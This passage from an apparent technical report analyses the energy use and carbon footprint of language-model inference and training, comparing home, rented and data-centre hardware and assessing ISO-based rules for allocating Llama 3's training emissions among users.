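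That should make quantization a poor choice for someone running a model alone, but Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Intelligence per Watt*. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The two studies used different models and in some cases different conversion methods, which may explain the conflict. An estimate for home use should not assume either result without a measurement on similar equipment.

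**Output length.** Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 in two ways, as an ordinary chatbot and as a reasoning model:

| | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
| Requests handled together | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer (Wh) | 0.026 | 0.61 |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long but took 23 times the energy. Long answers fill the server's memory, so it can handle fewer requests at once and each token takes more energy. Yang and Armour saw the same effect within single runs, where tokens near the end of very long answers used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start.

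Very short answers can use more energy per token because each request uses some fixed amount of energy whatever its length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer can lower the energy per token just by spreading that fixed amount over more tokens, while the total still rises. A per-token figure is therefore reliable only for answers of similar length to those in the test.

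The mix of tasks can outweigh all the other factors. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer and 150 Wh for a coding agent's job, which involves many calls to the model. Much of the evidence for the longer tasks comes from modelling or token logs rather than metered energy use. Still, if a host's customers switch from chat to coding agents, its energy per request could rise several hundredfold even if the model stays the same.

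### The same model in a data centre, on a rented server and on a desk

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran identical models on Nvidia's B200 and on Apple's M4 Max, a chip that Apple sells in both laptops and desktops. (They used a desktop.) They report correct answers per joule, which can be converted into energy per query. For Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as the smaller Llama 3, the results are:

| Setting | Hardware and load | Energy per query (Wh) |
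|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | M4 Max, one request at a time | 4.2 |
| Rented server with one user | B200, one request at a time | 1.8 |
| Busy data centre | B200, 64 requests at a time | 0.15 |

The personal computer used about 28 times as much energy as the busy data centre. The better chip accounts for a factor of 2.3 and batching for a factor of 12. All three values are high for a short question because the answers were evidently long. The B200 took about 25 seconds per answer when it processed them one at a time.

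These measurements cover only the processors, but including other electricity use would not change the ranking. Multiplying the data-centre figure by 1.72 to account for that use gives 0.26 Wh. The rest of a personal computer uses electricity too. Yang and Armour found that the whole chip package in Nvidia's small GB10 desktop machine used 1.69 times as much as its graphics processor alone.

Desktop hardware isn't inherently wasteful. When Yang and Armour kept the GB10 fully loaded with many simultaneous requests, it used about as much energy as a large workstation card running the same models. But a person working alone cannot send enough requests to keep it fully loaded.

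Apple's tests of larger models, published in October 2026, support the same conclusion. Adolf divides the peak power of a new Mac Studio, about 300 watts, by its speed of 19.7 tokens a second on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. This gives at most 15 joules per token, or about 2 Wh for a 500-token answer. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for a slightly larger Qwen model on a fully loaded B200. Adolf expects that 4-bit weights would cut the Mac's figure by a factor of three to four, which would still leave a wide gap between the two machines.

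Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *GreenBench*, reporting that a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip is 30 to 40 times more efficient per token than data-centre processors when each serves one user. Their evidence is weak because their software read at most 0.47 watts for the processor while it ran a model, barely more than the 0.27 watts it read when idle, and they assumed that the whole laptop drew 10 watts instead of metering it at the socket. The reported speeds also look wrong. They report 96.9 tokens a second on short answers from a 4.7-gigabyte model. Reading the model's weights once per token at that speed would require 455 gigabytes a second, but the laptop's memory can deliver only 273.

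Local use can still need less energy than hosted use when the alternative is a rented processor that sits idle most of the day. At 1,000 requests a day, a reserved B300 uses almost 6 Wh per request just while idle, more than the 4.2 Wh that the M4 Max used for a long answer.

The other is when a small local model replaces a much larger hosted one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated 80 million queries in a day, sending easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B on data-centre processors that handled 16 requests at a time. If the system chose the right model 80 percent of the time, total energy fell by 64 percent, which they attribute mainly to the smaller models. Running those models on a busy shared server would probably have saved even more.

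### When a cleaner grid reverses the result

A personal computer that uses 28 times as much energy as a data centre emits less only if its grid is more than 28 times cleaner. The table combines the energy figures for Qwen3-8B with average carbon intensities. The intensities for Sweden (8 grams per kWh) and Texas (333) come from Berget AI, and the one for France (22) is the figure used earlier.

| Setting | Sweden (mg CO2e per query) | France (mg CO2e per query) | Texas (mg CO2e per query) |
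|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 34 | 92 | 1,400 |
| Rented server with one user | 14 | 39 | 600 |
| Busy data centre | 1.2 | 3.3 | 51 |

Running the model at home in Sweden causes fewer emissions than sending the query to a busy data centre in Texas. In France, running it at home causes more emissions than the busy Texan data centre, but far fewer than a lightly used rented server in Texas. Within any one country, the busy data centre causes the fewest emissions. The table uses average emission factors, and marginal ones could change the order.

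It also leaves out manufacturing. Someone who buys a computer to run models should count the emissions from making it, but someone who already owns one for other work adds little to those emissions by running models on it.

Berget AI estimated emissions for a typical request to Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens. On identical hardware, using each place's average grid mix, the estimates are 0.4 grams per request in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Hardware manufacturing accounts for 89 percent of the Swedish figure, while electricity accounts for 90 percent of the Texan one. The request takes about 4 Wh, which is plausible for a large model with a long input, since Bahi's reference value for a chat about a long document is 2.9 Wh.

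Berget AI produced these figures about its own service, and it benefits if customers prefer Swedish data centres. It has published its method, so others can check the inputs, but the Texan result does not quite follow from them. Using 4 Wh at 333 grams per kWh emits 1.3 grams, whereas 90 percent of the 3.2-gram Texan total is 2.9. Cooling may explain much of the difference, because Berget AI says that PUE can approach 1.8 in hot climates. Even a PUE of 1.8 gives only 2.4 grams, and it is a pessimistic assumption for Texas, where the data centre that trained most of the OLMo models has a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2. With a PUE of 1.2, the Texan total would be about 1.9 grams including manufacturing, or five times the Swedish figure instead of 8.5 times.

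Outsiders usually have to estimate the energy use of commercially hosted models because they cannot meter the host's machines. *Token Arena* (2026), which compares hosted models, estimates their energy use from the chips' rated power, the response speed and a typical PUE for the region. None of these shows how many customers share a machine, which is the most important thing to know.

### How many requests match training

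The Allen Institute does not host its OLMo models commercially, so Morrison and colleagues simulated a deployment. They sent 2,400 prompts from real chat logs to a single H100 at three different rates and measured the electricity. The prompts and answers averaged a little over 200 tokens each. They then calculated how many such requests would emit as much as training the model, and did the same for some of Meta's models:

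| Model | Rate of requests | Energy per request (Wh) | Requests to match training emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 per second | 0.15 | 1.05 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 per second | 0.020 | 7.7 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | All at once | 0.0075 | 20.9 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 per second | 0.14 | 9.1 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 per second | 0.021 | 59.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All at once | 0.0046 | 276 billion |

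Across the OLMo models, the break-even point ranged from 441 million to 22 billion requests. A well-filled server needs more requests to match the energy used in training because each request uses less energy. Llama 3.1 8B needs 8 to 13 times as many requests as OLMo 2 7B at the same rate, largely because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion. Real break-even points would be lower because the simulation leaves out the electricity used to keep the model in memory and run the rest of the server.

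The same check for both sizes of Llama 3 uses the 5.4 GWh that follows from Meta's GPU-hours and rated power. At 0.3 Wh per request, the break-even point is

5.4 billion Wh ÷ 0.3 Wh = 18 billion requests,

or about a week of the messages that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. Spread over the 476 million downloads of Llama models, that is only 38 requests each, although many of those downloads were of other Llama generations.

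The 0.3 Wh comes from closed services, for which *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists company figures between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh. Measurements of open models in Bahi's database range from 0.03 to 1.9 Wh per response, depending mainly on model size. Across that range, the break-even point could be anywhere from 2.8 billion to 180 billion requests. At 0.3 Wh, the fuller training estimates of 6.9 to 10.4 GWh would raise the break-even point from 18 billion requests to between 23 billion and 35 billion.

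Newer models may need far fewer uses to consume as much energy as their training did. At Bahi's 150 Wh per coding job, a model that took 5.4 GWh to train would reach that point after 36 million jobs.

### A worked estimate for Llama 3 8B

An estimate for the smaller Llama 3 has to start from downloads. If the model accounts for about a tenth of all Llama downloads, it has been downloaded about 50 million times. The average number of requests per download is unknown, so the low, middle and high cases below assume 10, 200 and 10,000. A server that answers 8 requests a second handles 252 million in a year, so the average would reach 10,000 if only 2,000 of the 50 million downloads led to such a server. The middle case would require 40 of these servers.

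The energy per request comes from the measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly identical in size and design.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 500 billion |
| Energy per request (Wh) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Total energy (GWh) | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 70 |

Training this version took about 0.9 GWh, assuming the processors ran at their rated power. In the middle case, running the model adds less than a quarter of that.

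The estimated total depends much more on the number of requests than on the energy per request. If energy per request stays at its middle value and the number of requests varies from low to high, the total ranges from 0.01 to 10 GWh, a factor of 1,000. If the number of requests stays at its middle value and energy per request varies from low to high, the total ranges only from 0.05 to 1.4 GWh, a factor of 28.

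The extremes in the table are also unlikely, because the two inputs depend on each other. Servers handling 500 billion requests will be busy and use perhaps 0.02 Wh per request, for a total of 10 GWh instead of 70. Half a billion requests spread over many quiet servers would use about 0.14 Wh each, or 0.07 GWh in total. A more realistic range is therefore 0.07 to 10 GWh, or from less than a tenth of the training energy to about 11 times as much. Using 10 GWh would mean processing over 200 trillion tokens, more than twice the traffic in the whole OpenRouter study, so it is possible only if most use is on private servers.

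Home use needs a separate estimate. Scaling Apple's results down to a model with 8 billion weights gives at most 4.4 joules per token, or about 0.26 Wh for a 210-token answer. If 5 million people each asked 100 questions, they would use 0.13 GWh. That is two-thirds of the middle estimate for servers, which covers 20 times as many requests.

Token counts would narrow this estimate far more than better power measurements, which would help little. The cloud companies that host Llama 3 already have these counts, since they usually bill customers by the token.

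## Dividing the training footprint among users

Every company that fine-tunes Llama 3 depends on Meta's training run, so each could count the run's emissions in its own footprint. Suppose 146 fine-tuners do this. (Raza and colleagues give that number for Llama 3, although it is really the size of IBM's granite-3.1 family.) Each reports the full 2,290 tonnes, and the reports add up to

146 × 2,290 = 334,000 tonnes.

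If the fine-tuners of 50,000 derivatives each reported Meta's full training emissions, the total would be about 115 million tonnes. If they instead assumed that Meta had reported the emissions, and Meta left the reporting to its users, the reported total would be zero.

### The ISO procedure

Analysts call the division of a shared footprint allocation. In ISO 14044, ISO (2006) requires that the shares add up to the emissions of the process before the division, which rules out both of these outcomes. The standard then gives three steps in order of preference:

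1. Avoid allocation, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system to cover the other products' functions.
2. Divide the emissions according to physical relationships, meaning the way emissions change when the quantity of each product changes.
3. Divide them according to some other relationship, such as the products' economic value.

If more than one procedure seems to apply, the analyst has to show how the choice affects the result.

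Bashir and colleagues argue that system expansion, physical shares and economic shares all fail for open models. Their conclusion is mostly right, but two of their three reasons don't address the main difficulty.

Treating separate training runs as separate processes solves part of the problem of dividing emissions among users. Meta trained the two sizes of Llama 3 separately, and the smaller one caused about 390 of the 2,290 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A firm that uses only the 8-billion-parameter version therefore has no reason to take a share of the other 1,900. Fine-tuning is also a separate process, and its emissions belong to whoever did it. The emissions from training each size still have to be divided among everyone who uses that size.

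Bashir and colleagues reject system expansion because the products people build on a model, such as a medical chatbot and a tool for reading contracts, do not substitute for each other. But the method does not require them to. ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), an amendment to the standard, explains that the analyst subtracts the emissions of whatever outside product each co-product replaces, as in the earlier example of a data centre that sells its waste heat. For Llama 3, the analyst would ask what the hospital would have used without it. If the hospital would have trained a similar model, the subtraction is large. If it would have downloaded another existing model, the subtraction is close to zero. The amendment lists this as one of the method's weaknesses, since different choices of replacement can lead to significantly different results.

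Bashir and colleagues correctly object that nobody can observe each user's share of an open model's total use. Even with perfect meters, the physical step in ISO 14044 would not apply, because it depends on cause and effect. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* reserves that step for cases in which changing the amount of one product changes the inputs and outputs. The amendment gives the example of a chemical reaction that yields three products. The manufacturer can make more of one by changing the mix of ingredients, and chemistry shows how much of each ingredient that product needs. Meta's training run, however, would have emitted the same amount whether the small firm sent ten requests or ten million, so dividing its emissions by tokens is a convention that falls under the third step.

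One objection to dividing the training footprint by revenue is that companies will not disclose what they earn from a model. An analyst could estimate hosts' revenue from their published prices, but would also need token counts, which are missing too. People who run the model at home earn no revenue, so they would receive no share. *Market information in life cycle assessment*, a Danish government guide, notes that dividing by revenue is common in cost accounting. It adds that simple physical measures such as weight have largely lost credibility, except as a stand-in for revenue in some attributional studies. Token counts could also stand in for revenue, as a rough measure of who benefits.

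In *Review of the Allocation Procedure in ISO 14041*, which examined an earlier version of the standard, Ekvall (2000) took a stricter view of such conventions, holding that methods not based on cause and effect are adequate only where they have little effect on the result. By that test, dividing training emissions by tokens is adequate for a very heavily used model, where training adds little to each request's footprint, but not for a lightly used one.

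Bashir and colleagues mention one other possible approach, the GHG Protocol's rules for joint ventures, under which partners divide emissions by ownership or assign them to whoever has control. Under either rule, Meta would report all the emissions from training Llama 3, because it owned and controlled the training run and the model's users had no stake in it.

### Five rules on one set of numbers

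Bashir and colleagues list several rules for dividing training emissions, none of which has become a convention. The trainer can report all the emissions, publish an emission factor per download or per request, or leave each user to declare a fraction and explain it. Another option is to assign a share of each model's training emissions to its derivatives.

To compare them, assume that Llama 3 has 100 million downloads, 18 billion lifetime requests and 146 derivatives. Three of its users are:

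- a bank that downloads the model once and answers 900 million requests with it;
- the small firm, which downloads it 10 times, makes one of the 146 derivatives and answers 9 million requests;
- a software team whose automated tests download it 100,000 times and send one request each time.

For the declared fraction, every user is assumed to pick 1 percent. For the lineage rule, Meta is assumed to keep half of the emissions, with the other half divided equally among the 146 derivatives. The table leaves out each party's own fine-tuning and electricity use.

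| Rule | Meta | Bank | Small firm | Test team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer keeps everything | 2,290 t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factor per download (23 g) | 0 | 23 g | 229 g | 2.3 t |
| Factor per request (0.13 g) | 0 | 115 t | 1.1 t | 13 kg |
| Declared fraction (1%) | 0 | 23 t | 23 t | 23 t |
| Share passed down the lineage | 1,145 t | 0 | 7.8 t | 0 |

One rule assigns the entire training footprint to the trainer. The shares then add up to the total by definition, and a trainer such as Meta already has the data. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a similar standard. A provider's score covers development and training, and a consumer's score covers running the model, so each side measures what it can influence. The main loophole is that a company could pay a contractor to train a model and publish the weights, then download them like anyone else and report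 none of the training footprint. To prevent this, the rule has to treat whoever commissions a training run as its trainer. The rule also gives users no information about how much training went into the model they chose.

Anyone can calculate a share based on a factor per download, but that share has almost nothing to do with how much they use the model. The bank handles 5 percent of all requests and reports 23 grams, while the test team hardly uses the model and reports 2.3 tonnes. The bank could cut its share further by getting a copy from another company. The reported total is also unreliable, because Meta would have to set the factor before it knew the number of downloads. If Meta had expected 50 million downloads, the factor would have been 46 grams, and 100 million downloads would have produced reports totaling 4,580 tonnes, twice the real emissions.

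A factor per token or request follows use much more closely, and hosts can apply it with the counts they already keep for billing. But it has the same forecasting problem, and home users are unlikely to report. It also gives the developer a reason to overestimate use. If Meta predicted 180 billion requests instead of 18 billion, the factor would be a tenth as large and nine-tenths of the emissions would go unreported.

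Users can always calculate **a declared fraction** because they choose the number, but nothing makes the fractions add up to one. If the 146 fine-tuners each declare 1 percent, together they report 3,343 tonnes, about 1.5 times the total. If they each declare 0.1 percent, they report 334 tonnes, leaving 85 percent of the emissions unreported. A company that wants to report a small footprint can always find a method that gives a small fraction.

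Another rule passes a share of the training footprint down the lineage to each derivative model. The shares add up to the full footprint if everyone follows the rule, but they change with every new derivative. The bank reports nothing because it made no derivative, while an unused fine-tune gets the same 7.8 tonnes as a popular one. The small firm's share is about 4,000 times the 2 kg that a typical fine-tuning job emits. The firm can avoid it by leaving the parent field of its model card empty, so people who document lineage would be penalized and the public record would get worse.

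A different lineage rule avoids this incentive. In the Vector Institute's *Data & Impact Accounting* dashboard, which implements a proposal by Raza and colleagues, developers report only the training they added to each model. The dashboard then adds up the footprints of a base model and all its descendants to get a family total, counting each ancestor once. If someone merged two fine-tunes of Llama 3, adding both parents' histories would instead count Meta's run twice, for a total of 4,580 tonnes. The dashboard also shows the fraction of models with a disclosed footprint, since the total is a lower bound if any are missing.

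This is the trainer-keeps rule applied at each step of the lineage. It is the most practical candidate because it needs no forecast or information about how strangers use the model, and an honest fine-tuner loses nothing by naming the parent. Its totals omit any training that goes unreported. It also shows only who did which computing, not how much each user benefits from it.

### What recycling rules suggest

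Life-cycle analysts have long argued over a similar problem. Smelting aluminium from ore takes a lot of energy, and the metal may then be used in several products in turn, so analysts need a rule for how much of the smelting footprint to assign to each product.

Under the cut-off rule, the footprint of smelting a metal is assigned to the first product made from it, and the next product is assigned only the footprint of collecting and remelting. For open models, this is the same as the trainer-keeps rule. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends the cut-off rule for distillation, so the student model's account includes the electricity used to run the teacher but none of the teacher's own training. One of its reasons is that the accounts should reward distillation for taking less computing than training a comparable model from scratch. The drawback is that the student's footprint looks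 small partly because the training that made it possible is counted in another developer's account.

The 50/50 rule divides the footprint of smelting aluminium between the first product made from it and the last. A model family has no single last product, because it has many end points and people keep adding more. The closest equivalent is the lineage rule in the table, which assigns 1,145 tonnes to Meta and 7.8 tonnes to each derivative.

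The European Union's Circular Footprint Formula is part of its method for calculating products' environmental footprints. Its main element, for a product made entirely from recycled material, is

burden = A × recycling emissions + (1 − A) × primary emissions × quality ratio.

Primary emissions are the emissions from making the material new, and the quality ratio reflects any quality lost in recycling. The factor A lies between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on the market. It is low for metals, where demand for scrap is high. The supplier of the scrap receives a matching credit.

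With A at 0.2 and no loss of quality, the formula would assign each Llama 3 fine-tuner 80 percent of the training emissions, or 1,832 tonnes, plus a little for its own computing. With aluminium, the credits and charges balance because a tonne of scrap can go into only one tonne of new products. ISO's 2020 amendment follows the same logic by treating the earlier credit as an impact that recycled material carries into the next product. But people can copy weights without limit, and the 146 fine-tuners would together carry about 267,000 tonnes. If Meta took one credit of 1,832 tonnes, the reported total would be 117 times the real emissions. If Meta took a credit for every fine-tuner, the total would be correct, but Meta's own account would show about −265,000 tonnes.

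For recycling, ISO 14044 also allows allocation by the number of subsequent uses of the material if neither physical properties nor economic value works as a basis. Counting Meta's own use and the 146 derivatives gives 147 uses, or 15.6 tonnes each. These shares add up to the training footprint only until someone publishes another derivative.

### Spreading training over requests

Even if Meta keeps all the emissions in its own report, a user may want to know how much training lies behind each request. Amortization answers this by spreading a one-time footprint over the service it makes possible. Accountants do the same with the manufacture of servers. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) gives the formula for hardware:

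share = manufacturing emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Take a server with four processors, whose manufacture emitted 2,056 kg in total, and which lasts four years. A job that reserves one processor for a month gets

2,056 × 1/48 × 1/4 = 10.7 kg.

The formula works because the server has a fixed capacity of four processors for 48 months. A file of weights has no such limit, since one more user takes nothing away from the others. The foundation's report concluded that model training needs its own rule. The training footprint can be divided only by the model's actual use.

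With T for total training emissions, N for lifetime requests and c for the emissions of running the model for one request, the training charge per request is T/N. Training's share of the request's footprint is then

f = (T/N) ÷ (T/N + c) = T ÷ (T + N × c).

Bashir and colleagues apply this to a large model whose training took 45,000 MWh. The narrow boundary covers only the final training run, and the wide one also includes development.

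| | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training's share, narrow boundary | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Training's share, wide boundary | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Assuming 0.36 Wh per request and a two-year model life reproduces the narrow-boundary figures. At 10 million requests a day, the model answers 7.3 billion requests using 2,628 MWh, so the 45,000 MWh used for training is 94 percent of the total. At 2.5 billion a day, about ChatGPT's reported traffic, answering requests uses 657,000 MWh and training's share drops to 6 percent. Leaving training out of a per-request figure therefore omits little of the energy for a very popular service, but nearly all of it for a model with few users.

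These shares assume the same carbon intensity for training and use. If the developer trained the model in France at 0.022 kg per kWh and people ran it on a grid at 0.4, training's share at 100 million requests a day would be 9 percent instead of 63 percent.

Meta's training figures for both sizes of Llama 3 together imply emissions of 0.42 kg of CO2e per kWh. At that rate, running the model emits about 0.13 grams per request, assuming each request uses 0.3 Wh.

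| Lifetime requests | Training per request | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 1.3 g | 91% |
| 18 billion | 0.13 g | 50% |
| 180 billion | 0.013 g | 9% |

Analysts cannot see most of the requests, so they cannot say which row is right. The smaller version's 390 tonnes come to 0.78 grams per request if people sent it half a billion requests, and 0.0008 grams if they sent it 500 billion.

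Closed models have the same problem because their developers keep lifetime token counts secret. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests a default of 0.1 kg of training emissions per million tokens, which assumes 10,000 tonnes spread over 100 trillion tokens. In its example, a hypothetical company spends $100,000 a year on a model and uses 17.6 billion tokens. Training accounts for 1.8 tonnes, about a third of the 5.4 tonnes attributed to that use. Training's share would fall to 5 percent if the model's lifetime token count were ten times as high, and rise to 83 percent if it were a tenth as high.

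The 10,000 tonnes also look too high for the model they are based on. They come from the 11,390 tonnes that the paper quotes for Meta's Llama 3.3, alongside 7.0 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, emitting that much would require a grid that emits 2.3 kg per kWh, more than twice the rate of an old coal plant, so the tonnage probably covers other training runs too. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 7.0 million GPU-hours would emit about 2,100 tonnes, which would cut the default to 0.02 kg per million tokens if the lifetime token count stayed the same. A developer that trained a larger model, or counted its experiments, could still reach 10,000 tonnes.

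Because of this uncertainty, the paper recommends reporting training separately from the electricity used to run the model. Separate reporting also keeps amortized training out of decisions it should not affect. The emissions from training Llama 3 have already occurred, so a person who decides not to send a request does not prevent any of them. If the bank stopped using the model, the training emissions assigned to each remaining request would rise by about 5 percent, although nobody had emitted anything more. A customer who chose models by their combined figure would favour popular ones, even over a less popular model that uses less electricity per request.

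### Requests, tokens, device-seconds or value

The charge on a particular request also depends on the functional unit. ISO 14044 requires a unit that is clearly defined, measurable and consistent with the purpose of the study. Bashir and colleagues compare four main kinds:

| Unit | Ease of measurement | Match with computing used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | High | Weak | Requests differ 6- to 25-fold |
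| Output token | High | Moderate | Misses the cost of reasoning in short answers |
| Device-second | Moderate | Strong | Hard to forecast, means little to users |
| Value | Low | Variable | Subjective |

A device-second is one second of computing time on the processor that serves the request.

The method of dividing the training footprint matters because answers from the same model can differ greatly in length and energy use. Chung and colleagues found that a reasoning answer from Qwen 3 32B was 11 times as long as a chat answer and took 23 times the energy. Suppose a host serves equal numbers of reasoning and chat answers and has 0.26 grams of training emissions to divide between each pair.

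| Unit | Chat answer (g) | Reasoning answer (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Output token | 0.021 | 0.239 |
| Device-second, if power draw is steady | 0.011 | 0.249 |

Dividing the training footprint by requests assigns the chat user 12 times as much as dividing it by device-seconds would. Dividing it by tokens still assigns twice as much as device-seconds would, because each token of a long answer takes more energy.

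If the host divides the footprint by value and charges the same price for both answers, the result is the same as counting requests. Bashir and colleagues point out that dividing by value is also circular, since a model would appear cleaner whenever its owner found a more profitable use for it. They consider value suitable for a company's internal analysis but not for public figures.

Fairer units are harder to forecast. A developer can forecast requests from traffic alone, but forecasting tokens also requires the average length of an answer, and forecasting device-seconds requires the mix of easy and hard tasks. Similarly, in transport, emissions per passenger-kilometre are fairer than emissions per vehicle-kilometre because they reflect how full the bus is, but they require a forecast of passenger numbers.

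For text models, Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens as the unit, along with a figure based on computing time for comparing models. They prefer device-seconds for services that also handle images or sound. Tokens also suit open models because hosts already log them and could add up their counts without revealing what customers wrote. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a comparison between Llama 3 and Qwen 3 should use the same task as well as the same unit.

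Bashir and colleagues estimate that two defensible reports on the same model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude. They multiply factors of 5 for the boundary (the gap between BLOOM's narrowest and widest totals), 6 to 25 for the functional unit, and 2 for the model's lifetime. The product is between 60 and 250, so only the upper part of that range supports their claim. The factor of 6 to 25 also reflects differences between easy and hard requests, so reports from two companies with a similar mix of work would differ by much less.

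### Retirement, correction and updates

A developer that wants to publish each request's share of the training footprint at release has to guess how long people will use the model. Bashir and colleagues list lifetimes of about 13 months for Anthropic's Claude 2, 14 for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4, measured from release to retirement or replacement. Competitors largely determine these lifetimes, since a model loses its users when a better one appears. Traffic is just as hard to predict. ChatGPT's rose by 55 percent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A rise of that size over a model's whole life would cut each request's share by about a third.

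Bashir and colleagues propose starting with a cautious forecast, revising it every quarter or year, and settling the account when the developer retires the model. Suppose Meta had run Llama 3 as a closed service and forecast 18 billion requests:

| Stage | Calculation | Training per request |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2,290 t ÷ 18 billion | 0.13 g |
| After 3 billion requests, Meta cuts the lifetime forecast to 9 billion | 1,908 t remaining ÷ 6 billion | 0.32 g |
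| Meta retires the model after 6 billion requests in total | 2,290 t ÷ 6 billion | 0.38 g |

By the time the model was retired, Meta would have assigned only 1,336 tonnes to requests, leaving 954 tonnes unassigned. Under the proposal, Meta would then divide those 954 tonnes among all 6 billion requests and correct the figures it had already published. Without this correction, overestimating the number of requests would permanently leave part of the training footprint uncounted.

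An open model's training footprint cannot be divided among users once and for all, because people can keep using the model indefinitely. Meta can replace Llama 3 but cannot withdraw the copies, which people still run more than 31 months after its release. Users who reported a share of the footprint in 2024 are unlikely to correct it in 2027. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating use from downloads, surveys or samples of hosts' traffic, and stating how uncertain the estimate is.

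Training emissions can also be divided over a fixed period instead of a fixed number of requests. Spread over 24 months, Llama 3's training emissions come to 95 tonnes a month, and the allocation ends on a known date. But dividing each month's 95 tonnes among users still requires knowing that month's total use, and anyone who starts using the model in the 25th month is assigned none of the training emissions. The GHG Protocol's standard for company reports requires no forecast, because a company reports its emissions in the year they occur. Under that standard, Meta's training emissions belong in the years when it ran the processors, however long people use the model.

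Updates make it unclear when a model's training ends. Suppose Llama 3 has answered 9 billion of the expected 18 billion requests when Meta trains it further, emitting another 229 tonnes, and all users move to the new version. If Meta treats the update as part of the same model, it adds the 229 tonnes to the 1,145 not yet assigned, and each of the next 9 billion requests is assigned 0.15 grams. If Meta treats it as a new model, each of those requests is assigned only 0.025 grams, and the amount assigned to each of the first 9 billion doubles to 0.25 grams. A developer could therefore make each new version's emissions look low by giving it a new name and assigning most of the training emissions to the version it replaced.

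Version names can also make a release with a large footprint sound like a small update. *Hugging Carbon* lists disclosed emissions of 8,930 tonnes for the largest model in Meta's next release, Llama 3.1, alone. Adding that to Llama 3's footprint would raise the total nearly fivefold and assign the extra emissions to people who never used the larger model. If a developer continues training an existing model, the new version should carry part of the old footprint, but if it starts again from random weights, the new version should have a separate account. Outsiders can apply that test only if the developer says which it did.

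## Estimating what an open release changes

Training Llama 3 caused about 2,290 tCO2e of emissions, and those emissions would have been the same whether Meta published the weights or kept them private. A consequential account of the release therefore leaves them out and counts only what changed because the weights became public.

The training emissions result from Meta's earlier decision to train Llama 3. An estimate of the release's effects can leave them out only if Meta would have trained the model anyway, which is likely because it uses Llama models in its own assistant. If a laboratory trains a model only to give it away, the estimate has to include the emissions from training as well as those from the release.

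The counterfactual to publishing Llama 3 is a world in which Meta kept it private and every other model stayed available. Those models included several open ones from 2023, such as Mistral 7B, Falcon 180B and Meta's Llama 2. Many people who used Llama 3 would have used one of those instead.

### The four terms

The net change in emissions from publishing a model is

change = F + U − T + M

- **F** is added fine-tuning: emissions from derivatives that nobody would have made without the release. A firm that would otherwise have fine-tuned Mistral 7B adds almost nothing.
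- **U** is added use: emissions from requests that nobody would otherwise have sent to any model.
- **T** is avoided training: emissions from runs that other developers dropped because they could use the published weights.
- **M** is moved use: the change in emissions from requests that people would have sent anyway, but to a different model or host.

Moved use can raise or lower emissions:

M = moved requests × (emissions per request now − emissions per request before)

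In measurements, a Qwen3-8B query used 0.15 Wh in a busy data centre and 1.8 Wh on a rented server with one user. Moving a billion such queries from the first setting to the second would raise electricity use by 1.65 GWh, while moving queries from a large model to a small one on an equally busy server would lower it.

Analysts can put rough limits on F by counting derivatives. A host's token count covers U and M together, but it doesn't show which requests are new. T is even harder to estimate because it depends on training runs that never took place.

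### The case for savings

Sasha Luccioni, who led the study of BLOOM's footprint, makes an argument similar to Meta's claim that others need not repeat its pretraining. In Hugging Face's *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2025), she advises developers to look for an existing model before training one from scratch, which she says can emit 25 to 500 tonnes. She also argues that people choose lighter models when they are available. For example, the quantized version of Microsoft's Phi 2 had over 30 times as many downloads as the original.

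Luccioni does not measure avoided training or name a laboratory that cancelled a run. How much training a release avoids depends on what its users could otherwise have afforded. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) quotes a cost of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek's base model, which works out at $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, Llama 3's 7.7 million GPU-hours would cost about $15 million, and a fine-tune of 500 GPU-hours would cost $1,000. Few firms that spend $1,000 on a fine-tune would otherwise have spent $15 million on a base model, so nearly all the avoided training must come from the few laboratories that could have paid for it.

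A smaller firm might have trained a small, specialised model instead. Pretraining BERT, for example, took 368 kWh. Avoiding that run is a real saving, but Luccioni also reports that general-purpose models need 20 to 30 times as much energy as task-specific ones. Suppose a firm screens messages with the 8-billion version of Llama 3 at 0.02 Wh each, and a specialised model would have used a twenty-fifth of that. The extra electricity cancels the saving after

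368,000 Wh ÷ 0.0192 Wh = 19 million messages,

or a little over six months at 100,000 messages a day.

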